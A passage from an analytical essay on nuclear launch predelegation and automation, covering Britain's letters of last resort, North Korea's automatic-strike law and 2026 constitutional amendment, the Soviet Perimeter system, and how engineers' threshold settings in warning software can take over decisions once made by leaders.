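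### The letter in the safe

A government also has to decide how much to reveal about such permission. An enemy has less reason to try killing the president if it knows that retaliation will follow anyway, but if it also knows the exact conditions, it can look for ways round them. The United States kept even the existence of its instructions secret. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles feared that allies who learned of them would restrict American nuclear weapons on their soil or expel American forces.

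Britain's prime minister writes a letter to each submarine commander, known as a letter of last resort. The letter's existence is public, but only the prime minister knows its contents. According to Feaver and Geers, it is handwritten and is destroyed, presumably unread, at the end of the submarine's tour.

Keeping the British prime minister's letter sealed helps restrain officers. American commanders knew the terms of their permission in peacetime and could form their own views about how far it stretched, as LeMay seems to have done. A British commander who has not opened the letter does not know whether it would permit him to fire at all, because the prime minister may have told him not to. But the secrecy also rules out the kind of briefing that Eisenhower wanted, so the commander would discover any ambiguity in the letter only when nobody was left to clarify it.

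### North Korea's "automatic" strike

In September 2022 North Korea adopted a law that sounds much more like an automated system. APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law* explains that the new law replaced one from 2013 and set out the country's nuclear doctrine. According to the official text quoted in TASS's *North Korea legally seals its nuclear status*, all decisions about nuclear weapons belong to Kim Jong Un as president of the State Affairs Commission, the top government body.

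One clause of North Korea's nuclear law covers the possibility that Kim Jong Un cannot decide. If the nuclear command system "is placed in danger owing to an attack by hostile forces", a nuclear strike follows "automatically and immediately", according to the state news agency's English version, reproduced in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* adds that the strike goes ahead according to an "operation plan decided in advance", a phrase that many reports left out.

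Although the North Korean clause uses the word "automatically", it mentions no sensor, computer or other equipment. The Soviet "Dead Hand", by contrast, was a system that Feaver and Geers describe as providing for a nuclear response if it detected physical signs of a nuclear strike. The North Korean trigger would be hard to build into such a system. A device can register an explosion or a dead telephone line, but deciding whether an attack has put the command system "in danger" takes judgement, particularly since the law elsewhere also allows a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack on the leadership.

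The wording of North Korea's nuclear law fits standing orders to officers better than it fits a fully automated launch. Officers can carry out a plan decided in advance, and Bulin reports in *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* that the law provides for a nuclear command body whose members Kim Jong Un appoints and who assist him from decision to execution. In *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, written for CSIS soon after the law appeared, Ellen Kim took the automatic-strike clause as a commitment to "automation of command and control at lower levels of authority" and worried about its effect in a crisis. That phrase combines automation with delegation. If lower-level officers launch on standing orders, the strike is automatic only in that they are not supposed to reconsider.

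The clause is plainly also a threat. The Arms Control Association reads it as a signal that killing the leadership, which South Korea and the United States have rehearsed in exercises, would not stop North Korea from using its weapons. Cheong Seong-chang, a South Korean researcher quoted in the Taipei Times (2022), pointed out that Kim does not need a law to launch a nuclear strike. Cheong thinks the law justifies such a strike in advance, at home and abroad. A government can publish such a threat without having a plan to carry it out.

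North Korea has since amended its constitution twice on nuclear matters. In September 2023 parliament added the nuclear policy to it, as DW's *North Korea enshrines nuclear weapons in constitution* (2023) reported. The second amendment, of 23 March 2026, directly concerns delegation. South Korea's government released a text in May, and North Korea posted its own in November, which confirmed the earlier reports, according to Reddy's *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (2026).

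Article 89 of North Korea's new constitution gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and adds that he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state's nuclear command organisation. This translation comes from the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026), which sets it beside the old version. The institute's commentary paraphrases "may" as "should", which is much stronger than its translation supports. Several outlets reported in May that the new constitution requires an automatic strike if someone assassinates Kim, including Fox News in *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike*, but the sentence that Fox quotes as an update is nearly identical to the 2022 clause.

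The automatic strike comes from the 2022 law, and the constitution adds an option to delegate. Analysts disagree about how much this option changes. The Institute for the Study of War considers the provision North Korea's first mention of nuclear delegation and connects it with two problems. South Korea plans precision strikes on the North's leaders and launchers, and the North's increasingly mobile missiles may lose contact with the capital when they disperse. *Quick Take* (2026), published by the North Korea specialist website 38 North, finds it highly probable that the provision only publicises existing plans, which the 2022 law had already hinted at.

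Bulin suggests that the American seizure of Venezuela's president in January 2026 and the killing of Iran's supreme leader that February prompted the change. These events may have affected the timing, but a fear of decapitation had already shaped the 2022 law.

Han Ki Bum, a former deputy director of South Korea's intelligence service, read the amendment in almost the opposite way, telling DW that it enshrines Kim's exclusive right to use nuclear weapons. The two readings are compatible, because a ruler with sole authority can use it to authorise other people, as Eisenhower did, and remains in charge until he does so.

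On this evidence, the law most likely describes standing orders that the regime publishes as a threat. Nobody outside the regime can tell whether Kim has delegated anything, and the legal text alone would not let an officer fire. If the warheads are still in storage under a party committee when a missile crew loses contact with the capital, the crew can't launch immediately, whatever its orders.

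### Automated authority on computer networks

Feaver and Geers wrote their chapter mainly to ask whether officers who defend computer networks should also have advance permission to respond. They found that permission might not be enough, because the damage in a cyber attack is often done before an officer can collect evidence and prepare a response. The cyber counterpart of nuclear predelegation may therefore be "the automated authority to respond", in which software acts without a human decision. They consider some automation of this kind inevitable, especially in defence.

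Surprise also pushes leaders towards looser rules. Antivirus companies were already collecting more than 100,000 new samples of malicious code a day in 2011, and no president could write conditions for each. Technical complexity has a similar effect, since policymakers may not understand the choices well enough to make them during an attack. Feaver and Geers therefore expect predelegation to be more flexible for cyber operations than for nuclear weapons.

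Such flexibility is tolerable because the software would mostly block attacks. It can isolate malicious code even if no one knows who sent it, and the effects of a cyber operation are often temporary and sometimes reversible. But to strike back, the defender has to identify the attacker, which may take a long investigation, and a serious counterattack needs so much human planning that advance permission would save little time.

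In the nuclear case, Feaver and Geers think that removing the president from the decision would usually save enough time by itself. In most scenarios the commander would have enough warning to deliberate, and a purely automatic response was one of the main things people feared about predelegation. Presidents accepted the risk of trusting officers because nuclear war threatened the country's survival, but those stakes also made a mistaken response much worse than a wrongly blocked network connection.

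The contrast in speed is smaller than it first appears. Feaver and Geers note that cyber operations typically unfold at human speed, through many stages at which a defender can intervene. A nuclear commander may also have less time than they suppose. Under "Furtherance" he had to make every effort to reach the president before retaliating, so he could begin deliberating only after those efforts had failed. A submarine crew that can hide for weeks has time for that delay, but the commander of a missile force that must fire before incoming warheads destroy it may have only minutes left.

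## Automation as delegation to the machine

An officer with advance permission to use nuclear weapons has to judge whether the president can be reached and whether an attack has begun. A government that has a machine make these judgments seems to delegate to it, much as Eisenhower delegated to his generals.

1. A leader delegates a decision by letting someone or something else settle whether the conditions for acting are met.
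2. Some automated systems settle whether the conditions for nuclear use are met.
3. A leader who relies on such a system therefore delegates the decision to it.

It is hard to deny that the second step is possible, since an engineer can wire a sensor to a launcher. Most of the dispute is about the first step and whether it should include the words "or something".

The legal scholar Ashley Deeks accepts a cautious version of the conclusion for war in general. In *Delegating war initiation to machines* (2024), she reasons that states may come to see autonomous systems as necessary against hypersonic missiles, which leave very little time to respond. Using such systems to start hostilities, she writes, "may effectively constitute a delegation" of the decision to a machine. Her earlier article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force* (2018), opens with a scenario from a New York Times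 blog. Estonian and Russian patrols, each with an armed robot, meet on their snowy border. An Estonian soldier trips, his rifle goes off, and the Russian robot detects the shots and reacts at once. A Russian soldier might have seen the man fall, but no Russian judged whether the shots were an attack, a question with large consequences.

### Can a leader delegate to a thing?

A leader can delegate a decision to a computer even though it holds no office and no legal authority. A lawyer might object that the leader has kept the whole decision, because delegation in law usually passes a power from one office-holder to another. But a delegation can be unlawful and still happen. If a president let a golf partner decide whether to retaliate, critics would complain that he had no right to delegate the decision to a private citizen. That complaint makes sense only if he had delegated it. Deeks treats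 whether a leader may hand over a decision to go to war as a separate legal question, and she advises states to check any such use of autonomy against their own law. According to UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*, she wants Congress to legislate for strong oversight.

People can also leave judgement to a machine while keeping the formal authority to decide. During the Iraq War of 2003, crews of American Patriot air-defence batteries had the final say over firing, and nobody had given their automated radar system any authority. Yet the crews shot down two friendly aircraft, partly because they trusted incorrect signals from the radar. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) cites Army research that found the operators had in essence ceded control to the machine.

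A machine has no interests of its own, either. Much of the worry about predelegation was that a general might want something the president did not, whereas a computer has no career and no fear of death. *Computer says war*, an article on AI and decisions to use force, warns of a widespread tendency to see the latest AI systems as increasingly "human". The absence of interests removes one of the main reasons to distrust whoever holds delegated power, but it doesn't show that the leader has kept the decision. A perfectly loyal officer still decides for the president if he has to work out from what he sees whether the capital is gone, and he may get it wrong. Lin's imagined warning computer, which had no desire for war, would similarly have mistaken the training tape for an attack.

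No one can order or punish a machine as they would an officer. A superior can telephone an officer and explain that an explosion was an accident, whereas a simple launch device responds only to the inputs its designers chose. The threat of a court martial gives an officer a reason to stay within his instructions, but with a machine a government has to rely on testing beforehand. The threat of punishment probably matters less for nuclear weapons than for rifles, though, because an officer who believes his country has just been destroyed has little reason to fear a trial.

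Responsibility is a harder issue. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine does serious harm that its makers and users neither intended nor could have foreseen, so that it seems unfair to blame them and pointless to blame the machine. If delegating means making someone else answerable, no leader can delegate to a machine. But on that view, people are answerable for everything the machine does. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, insists that the moral burden has to stay with the humans who decide when and how to use force, and that leaders must not treat AI as a substitute for conscience. A leader can carry that burden and still have delegated the decision, just as the owner of a guard dog is to blame for a bite even though the dog picked the victim.

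In another article, Deeks argues that international law requires a state that resorts to force to act in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way. A court or an inquiry applying this standard to a launch machine would mainly consider whether leaders, when they switched it on, had good grounds for expecting it to tell an attack from an accident. They could fail that test even if the machine never fired.

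The standard doesn't automatically favour human decisions. Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, point out that algorithms could make decisions about force more accurate but also bring new dangers, and Filler thinks that refusing AI that could reasonably reduce civilian harm may also be a moral failure. Heller (2023) objects that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with a very specific kind of human soldier, one who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. A fair comparison for a launch machine would be a frightened officer with bad information.

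### The cases a leader leaves open

These objections establish that a machine lacks much of what defines an officer. But a machine may share an officer's discretion, and delegation can be defined by discretion alone. Under that definition, a leader delegates the cases whose outcome he did not settle in advance.

A leader can specify in advance whether the officer or the machine should fire or hold in some situations, and leave the rest to their discretion. Delegation comes in degrees, because this discretion matters more when the unspecified situations are likely to arise and when a wrong decision would be disastrous.

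Even after a human has made the main decision, some decisions can be left to a machine. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former arms-control director at the US National Security Council, imagines a president who approves "option 1A", an attack on China's nuclear forces. Autonomous weapons already in the region then find and strike their targets without separate approval for each. Vaddi stresses that no American nuclear delivery system works this way now and that he is thinking perhaps 30 years ahead. In his scenario, if a Chinese missile truck were parked beside a hospital, the decision whether to strike it would be left to a weapon.

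Three simple devices illustrate what counts as delegation under this definition. The first is a timer, which a leader sets to launch a missile at noon on Thursday unless somebody resets it. The missile will launch whether the enemy attacks, retreats or surrenders on Wednesday, and the leader knows this when setting the timer. The arrangement is reckless, but it leaves nothing for the machine to decide, because the leader has made the whole decision and the timer only delays its effect.

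Suppose the device fires only when all three of its sensors are on, one for light, one for ground shock and one for radioactivity. Each sensor is either on or off, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and the device fires on exactly one of them. A leader can read the complete list in a minute, but nobody can list every event that might produce those readings. The leader wanted to retaliate for an attack, but the sensors only test for an explosion. If one of the country's own warheads exploded by accident nearby, all three would respond and the device would launch.

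That gap is closer to a mistake in the rule than to discretion, because anyone who had asked beforehand what would happen after an accident could have worked out the answer. The "Furtherance" orders went wrong over China in much the same way, since they contained a definite answer that was out of date. Horowitz and colleagues note that rule-based systems often perform poorly in novel situations. They also describe eight American F-22 fighters that lost navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications in 2007, when a software fault appeared as they crossed the international date line.

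Suppose instead that a learned classifier takes 1,000 sensor readings and launches when its estimate of the probability of an attack passes 99 per cent. Even if each reading is only on or off, there are 2^1000 possible combinations. A rule requiring all 1,000 sensors to agree would cover every combination in one sentence, but nobody has such a short description of what the classifier does. To find out what it does in a particular case, engineers generally have to run it on that case, and they can only run it on cases they think of.

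Two classifiers trained on the same examples can give the same results on every test and still classify a new signal differently. If a leader picks one because it runs faster, that choice might determine whether a strange radar echo starts a nuclear war, even though no one considered the echo or wrote a rule that covers it. This is why, of the three devices, the classifier can most plausibly be said to exercise discretion.

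The leader has not determined the classifier's response to every possible input, even though its fixed parameters have done so from the day of installation. An officer's reaction might also follow inevitably from his training and temperament, but we would not conclude that the president had made the officer's decision.

Testing can show, case by case, what a machine will do in situations that a leader did not decide in advance. A classifier that engineers have frozen and tested widely leaves fewer of these cases uncertain than one that keeps learning in service. For nuclear attack, however, there is very little to test against, and Horowitz and colleagues conclude that a system trained to warn of a coming attack could at best report that something was out of the ordinary. They add that an opponent can fool such systems with specially constructed data or corrupt the examples from which they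 learn. An enemy might therefore determine how the machine responds in some of the cases that the leader left undecided.

A machine can have discretion in this sense without being able to exercise judgement. An officer who meets a case his instructions do not cover can consider what they were for, look for other evidence, and refuse to act. A classifier that sorts signals has the same latitude but can do none of these things. A more general AI system might consult other evidence, but the leader would then be leaving even more cases for the system to decide.

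### Perimeter, step by step

The Soviet Union came closest to building a launch machine. Its command was so centralised that an attack on Moscow might have prevented any retaliation. In the 1970s its engineers began work on a system to get round this, called Perimeter and known in the West as Dead Hand. According to a 2012 West Hawaii Today article about Colonel Valery Yarynich, who helped perfect it, the system was "partially automatic" and went on combat duty in 1985.

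The Russian arms expert Podvig (2025) explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order in peacetime. The leadership first had to send a "preliminary command", probably after a conference call between the general secretary, the minister of defence and the chief of the General Staff, the top military body. Podvig thinks the general secretary almost certainly could not order a launch alone. Because the preliminary command did not launch anything, leaders could send it without being very sure of an attack. It also authorised at least one reserve command post to order a launch later, under certain conditions.

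*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book edited by Podvig, gives the three conditions. The supreme commander must have given advance authorisation, the equipment must confirm that contact with him is lost, and detectors must register nuclear explosions on national territory. The chapter mentions seismic detectors, while a Soviet general who had been responsible for missile control systems listed detectors for light, radioactivity and overpressure (the sudden rise in air pressure from a blast). Horowitz and colleagues report that the system would also wait about 15 minutes to an hour for an order to halt.

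If none came, the launch order had to reach the missiles even though the country's communications had probably been wrecked. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, describes the route using interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. A radio station near Moscow sent the order through a buried low-frequency antenna to sites as far as 600 miles away. Command rockets at those sites took off automatically and broadcast the order and the unlocking codes as they flew over the missile fields. Missiles in silos could then launch without any action by their crews, and Blair says mobile missiles on trucks could too. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* calls the system very similar to the American rockets that broadcast launch codes.

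On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles that took off 40 minutes apart, but did not understand the test. According to Blair, the General Staff had activated the system from a simulated war room in Leningrad. The Moscow station sent the order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site, the rocket relayed it from space to a missile in Kazakhstan, and that missile flew to a test range in Kamchatka.

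Blair and Podvig differ over who switches the system on. Blair says the General Staff sends the activating message, which contains part of the codes it withholds from lower units to stop them from launching. Podvig says the preliminary command requires authorisation from the national leadership. The two accounts may describe successive steps, with leaders approving the command and officers transmitting it. If they do not, Blair's version gives the military far more control.

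### How automatic was it?

Accounts also differ about what the crew in the bunker could decide. Blair writes that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was "totally automated". Varfolomei Korobushin, the general who listed the sensors and a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, went further in a 1992 interview collected in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). He said the system would launch all the remaining missiles even if every leader and command centre had been destroyed, and that nobody would need to push a button. Asked whether an earthquake might trigger it, he replied that it was not on and was to be activated only in a crisis.

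The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote *The Dead Hand*, a book on the Cold War arms race, describes a crew with a real role in the launch decision. Daily Kos (2009) relays a matching account. Three or four duty officers sat in a concrete globe deep underground with a checklist: was the switch on, was contact with the Kremlin and the commanders cut, and was there seismic or other evidence of nuclear strikes? If all three answers were yes, they had the power to launch. Soviet planners had drawn up a version without the officers but dropped it as too risky. In Yarynich's account, which Horowitz and colleagues summarise from a magazine article by Nicholas Thompson, human duty officers also receive launch authority at the end.

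In Hines and colleagues' project, some Soviet witnesses said that a dead hand was never put into operation. Horowitz and colleagues cite these witnesses but think it is unclear whether they meant the whole system or only a fully automatic version. The Russian government maintains that a human is always in control, according to the Clingendael Spectator's *Will humans and/or machines save us from nuclear doomsday?* (2021).

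On balance, the evidence suggests that the system needed a human order. Podvig cites Soviet documents in which officials discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s, which they would have switched on in a "threatening period" and disclosed to the enemy. The idea lacked support among the leaders, and he concludes that the system never operated that way. One reason, according to the 2001 chapter, was that planners feared nobody might be able to stop the automatic sequence once it had started. Korobushin, whose account points the other way, had direct knowledge, but the record of his interview is a summary written from notes. His remark about the button would also be accurate if he was thinking of the missile crews, whom the command rockets did bypass.

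These accounts agree, but they are not independent. The 2001 chapter states that there is almost no information about Russian command and control and draws mainly on Blair and Yarynich, and Podvig's list of conditions also relies partly on Yarynich. Podvig says it is unknown how much autonomy the crew had.

That unknown matters most for delegation. If the officers only had to confirm three facts and turn a key, they were following the same kind of checklist as the three-sensor device, with no discretion. If they could ask whether the explosions looked like an attack or an accident, and could decline to fire, they had more discretion than any American general under "Furtherance", even though the generals held high rank and knew what the president had in mind. The word "human" covers both cases. But even a crew without permission to refuse could have done so, unlike a relay.

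The five questions about any command arrangement separate the version with a deciding crew from the automatic version that planners rejected.

| Question | Crew decides | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Who has authority? | The leaders, then the crew if the conditions arise | The leaders, who use all of it in advance |
| Who has the ability? | The crew, once the system is active | The equipment, once the system is active |
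| Who judges the conditions? | Sensors report and the crew judges | Nobody at the time; the equipment applies a test that people chose earlier |
| When does control pass? | When contact is lost after activation | When contact is lost after activation |
| Can the centre take it back? | While communications work; after that only the crew can hold back | Only while a stop order can get through |

If a crew makes the final decision, Perimeter is close to predelegation. Blair made this comparison, writing that American commanders had authority to retaliate under similar conditions, with "less technical gadgetry but more distribution of launching authority". The Soviet version moved the decision from a handful of senior generals to a few duty officers whom the leaders may never have met.

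The automatic version of Perimeter would have been a launch machine in the full sense, but a weak case of delegation because it had little discretion. Its conditions were few and its designers could state them, so the leader who switched it on could have known how it would respond to any set of readings. The planners were frightened that they might be unable to stop it, but a system can be impossible to stop without having any discretion, as the timer shows. Replacing Perimeter's detectors with a learned classifier would add discretion without making the system easier to stop.

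The system's present condition is uncertain, and no public account shows how much of it is automatic now. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was spending heavily to keep it modern and on alert at all times. In 2009, Thompson described it as still in place but "on lower alert" in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*. The Clingendael Spectator reports that Russia announced in 2011 that it had reactivated the system, which suggests a lapse that neither Blair nor Thompson mentioned. Podvig wrote in February 2025 that today's procedures may differ from the Soviet ones but that the basic operations had probably stayed the same.

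### Did it take the pressure off?

Yarynich defended Perimeter as a safety measure. He and another Soviet source, Zheleznyakov, told Thompson that its purpose was to stop Soviet leaders from launching too early. A passage from Thompson's account, reproduced in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, says the Soviets "built a system to deter themselves". A leader who hears that missiles may be on their way and fears that waiting will cost him any chance to reply has reason to fire at once. With Perimeter he could switch on the system and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow without him if the attack was real and that nothing would happen if the alarm was false.

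A simple calculation shows how this could work. Let p be the probability that the warning is true, and d the probability that waiting for proof would destroy the ability to retaliate. Let L be how bad the leader thinks losing that ability would be, and W how bad launching on a false alarm would be. Launching at once looks better than waiting when p × d × L > (1 − p) × W, or p > W / (W + dL). If the leader thinks the two outcomes are equally bad and is sure that waiting would be fatal (d = 1), he will launch on any warning that is more likely true than false. If Perimeter cuts d to 0.1 and he still weighs the outcomes equally, he needs to be 91 per cent sure that the warning is true.

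The benefit of Perimeter depends on how much worse the leader considers a mistaken launch than losing the ability to retaliate. If he considers it ten times worse, he would need to be 91 per cent sure that an attack was real before launching without Perimeter, and 99 per cent sure with it. The system would change his decision only if his confidence fell between those two figures.

Some of the history fits Yarynich's claim. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which, as Horowitz and colleagues point out, made sense if the main aim was to reassure Moscow but not if it was to deter Washington. This is only moderate evidence, since the Soviet Union kept most military matters secret, and the abandoned plan to announce the automatic mode shows that some officials saw that mode as a deterrent.

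It is less clear that leaders were under much pressure in the first place. Podvig argues that Soviet strategic forces faced no "use them or lose them" problem because planners expected to lose most of their land-based weapons and to retaliate with the rest. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. But surviving launchers are useless without an order, so confidence in retaliation always depended on a command system that could deliver one. Perimeter was part of that system, so it may be one reason for the lack of pressure that Podvig describes.

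Korobushin, by contrast, recalled that his main objective was to be able to launch as soon as the Soviet Union detected an attack. He said that a decision could travel from Moscow to every launch site in 13 seconds. Leaders could take more than ten minutes to decide and still fire before the first warheads landed. If officers expected a war to go that way, Perimeter was a backup in case that plan failed, and leaders were still under pressure to decide on the basis of a warning. No Soviet leader is known to have held back in a crisis because of Perimeter, and those who claim that it had this purpose include a man who helped to build it.

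The arithmetic also assumes that waiting is safe, but an active Perimeter makes it less so. A RAND analysis of inadvertent nuclear war includes a false indication of attack from Perimeter among its scenarios. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know but certain to rise in a crisis, when leaders would switch the system on. According to Podvig, the designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as probable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. That target did not cover a launch by Perimeter after an explosion was mistaken for an attack, because such a launch would have been authorised.

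A single nuclear explosion in Moscow is the most troubling case. Podvig notes that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for one detonation, presumably because they would have taken it for an accident. But an explosion during a crisis that killed those leaders, the people most likely to show restraint, would have met every condition on the checklist. Only the duty officers could then have prevented a launch, provided they were allowed to use their own judgment.

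In Thompson's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*, Yarynich described the system's advantage as "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military." This claim is plausible for a leader facing an ambiguous radar warning, because a leader who no longer has to decide alone in ten minutes is less likely to make a terrible mistake. The claim is weaker once there has been a real explosion. If the crew's job was only to confirm three conditions, nobody alive at the moment of launch would have decided on it. The responsibility would rest with the leaders who had switched the system on and the people who had chosen the conditions.

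## Automation as delegation to those who configure it

If Perimeter's crew only had to confirm three facts, someone else had already decided what counted as a nuclear explosion. An engineer must have set how strong a ground shock had to be for a detector to register it, and probably no general secretary ever looked at that threshold.

Configurers, the people who make choices like this one, may gain the discretion once held by the person on duty. The table pairs some judgements an officer might make during an alert with the settings that can replace them.

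| What an officer judges during an alert | What a configurer sets beforehand |
|---|---|
| Does this radar echo look like a missile? | The detection rule, or the examples the system learns from |
| Is the evidence strong enough to wake the president? | The alarm threshold |
| Is an attack likely this week? | The assumed probability of attack |
| Which responses are worth mentioning? | The menu of options |
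| What should we do if a sensor goes silent? | The default setting |
| Who needs to know? | The routing of messages |

### Student grants and speeding fines

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002), the best-known account of this change, describes how computers took over the work of two non-military branches of Dutch government.

Officials once decided almost everything about student grants. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Now and then the department head saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called such officials street-level bureaucrats and argued that their daily decisions become the real public policy.

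The department began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. But automating one step meant standardising the step before it, which reduced the officials' leeway. By the early 1980s they could only accept or reject the computer's proposals, and in practice they pressed a button to accept. After a detailed new law in 1986, clerks typed in forms and the computer decided. By the time Bovens and Zouridis wrote, students were increasingly entering their own data, and a person looked at a case only if the student objected.

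Speeding fines changed in the same way. A police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed that a road sign had been missing. Under a system introduced in 1990, cameras photograph the number plate and computers send out the fine. The new law did not let anyone reduce it for a missing sign.

Bovens and Zouridis argue that system designers, legal staff and IT experts acquired the discretion that the officials lost, because someone has to turn each vague legal term into a definition that a computer can apply. For example, the designers of the student grant system used their own interpretation of the rules on travel expenses, which an administrative court later rejected.

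The theory concerns "decision-making factories", agencies that handle thousands of similar cases under if-then rules, and leaves open whether it extends to work such as policing or nursing. A decision to launch nuclear weapons is far from routine. Missile warning is much closer to routine, since sensors constantly register rocket launches and harmless events that software has to sort. The theory therefore fits the preparation of a nuclear decision better than the decision itself.

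The Dutch designers' mistake also had victims who could go to court. A badly chosen threshold in a warning system may have no visible effect for decades, until the system has to assess a possible attack, and the victims of an error would then have no chance to appeal.

### What later research confirms and disputes

*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that the computer decided 77 per cent of Dutch child benefit applications without an official in 2014, and about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns that citizens submit each year. Programmers had added to this old software for so long that even IT experts could not isolate the rules it applied, so some of the discretion that had moved to the designers was no longer held by anyone.

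Formally, software engineers still worked under the authority of ministers and senior managers, who had to approve each new application. But at the agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of developers in a separate building was free to propose improvements and steered much of what the agency built, despite having no formal power. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. A minister who approves a program without being able to evaluate it keeps formal authority but gives up most of the real authority.

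Other researchers doubt that the front line lost as much discretion as the theory implies. Zouridis and colleagues cite earlier work by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that officials kept room for interpretation and that computers concealed their discretion instead of moving it. An official who can't change a decision may still be able to change the information that goes into it. De Boer and Raaphorst (2023) surveyed 549 Dutch inspectors and found that automation made them feel they had less discretion. Yet they found no evidence that it had curtailed their discretion, and it was associated with both more accommodating and more legalistic styles of enforcement. Busch and Henriksen reviewed 44 articles in *Digital Discretion* and noted that researchers had paid less attention to whether any of this changes policy outcomes.

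The evidence that automation gives designers more discretion is therefore stronger than the evidence that it takes discretion away from officials. Some officers still working in a nuclear warning centre will probably find ways to use their own judgement, whatever the software was meant to do.

However, *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) calls the discretion that designers encode asymmetric. An official can soften a harsh rule for one person, but softening a rule inside a computer requires redesigning the system, which nobody would have time to do during a nuclear alert.

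### How sure is sure enough?

A simple calculation shows how much a setting can decide. Suppose a government installs a system that combines all its sensor data and either reports an attack to the president or stays silent. Let p be the probability, given the data, that an attack is under way. Let C_F be the cost of a false report and C_M the cost of a missed attack. As in the Perimeter calculation, the comparison is between two expected costs. The system should report when p × C_M is greater than (1 − p) × C_F, that is, when

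p > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

If the government thinks a false report is nine times as bad as a missed attack, the threshold is 90 per cent. A government might weigh the errors this way because a false report could start a nuclear war, whereas a country with enough surviving forces can still retaliate for an attack that its warning system missed. A government whose whole arsenal sits in a few exposed silos might choose the opposite ratio.

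The probability p depends on the prior, which is how likely an attack was before the sensors registered anything, and on the strength of the evidence. That strength is how many times more likely the sensor readings are if there is an attack than if there isn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an attack after the evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by this strength.

A prior of 1 in 10,000 means odds of 1 to 9,999, and a probability of 90 per cent means odds of 9 to 1. Raising the probability from that prior to 90 per cent therefore requires evidence that favours attack by 9 × 9,999 = 89,991 to 1. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

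| Prior probability of attack | Cost of false report to cost of missed attack | Threshold | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 89,991 to 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 to 1 | 99% | 989,901 to 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 9 | 10% | 1,111 to 1 |
| 1 in 100 (crisis) | 9 to 1 | 90% | 891 to 1 |

Suppose a satellite and a radar each produce readings that are 300 times more likely in an attack than otherwise. If their errors are independent, the combined evidence is 300 × 300 = 90,000 to 1. That is just enough for a report in the first row, less than a tenth of what the second row requires, and about a hundred times what the crisis setting requires. If a single fault could have produced both readings, the combined evidence may be close to 300 to 1, which is too weak for any row. Whether to treat the sensors as independent is therefore also a setting.

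No instrument can measure the cost ratio, which depends on what the president would do with a report, how well the forces would survive an attack, and how many foreign deaths count as much as one death at home. A president might reasonably want to make these judgments personally, but an engineer who enters a value such as 0.9 makes them for the president.

The prior is also political because, in a crisis, it is an estimate of what a foreign government intends. Evidence of 891 to 1 means an 8 per cent chance of attack on the peacetime prior and a 90 per cent chance on the crisis prior. Whoever changes the prior can therefore trigger an alarm even when the evidence has not changed. Raising the prior in a crisis may be correct, because attacks are more likely then. But presidents normally debate an enemy's intentions with their advisers, and here a number in a settings file might replace that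 debate.

In practice, nobody may write down how bad a false report is compared with a missed attack, or the prior probability of an attack. Many standard classification programs use a threshold of 50 per cent unless someone changes it, and leaving it there treats the two errors as equally bad. Training data can also set the prior. If engineers train a system on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, they build in a prior of 50 per cent. When that system reports a 90 per cent probability of attack, the evidence favours an attack by only 9 to 1, and with a true prior of 1 in 10,000 the probability is about 0.09 per cent. Engineers know how to correct for this, but to do so they must state how likely an attack is.

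Some settings are technical and depend on questions of fact that an engineer is the right person to answer, such as how often a satellite mistakes sunlight on cloud for a rocket plume. Configurers also do not gain all the discretion the officer had. With a learned classifier, they choose roughly how often it errs and in which direction, but not how it classifies a particular echo.

### The plan with one real option

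Planners held the same kind of power before AI had any role in nuclear weapons systems. In August 1960 Thomas Gates, the secretary of defence, set up a staff to write SIOP-62, the first integrated American plan for nuclear war. He placed the staff at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command in Omaha, under that command's chief, General Thomas Power. The planners chose the targets, the weapons for each target and the methods for calculating damage. They counted destruction by blast and ignored fire, so a target seemed to need more explosive power than it did. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, inspected their work that November and warned of overkill, but Eisenhower approved the plan in December.

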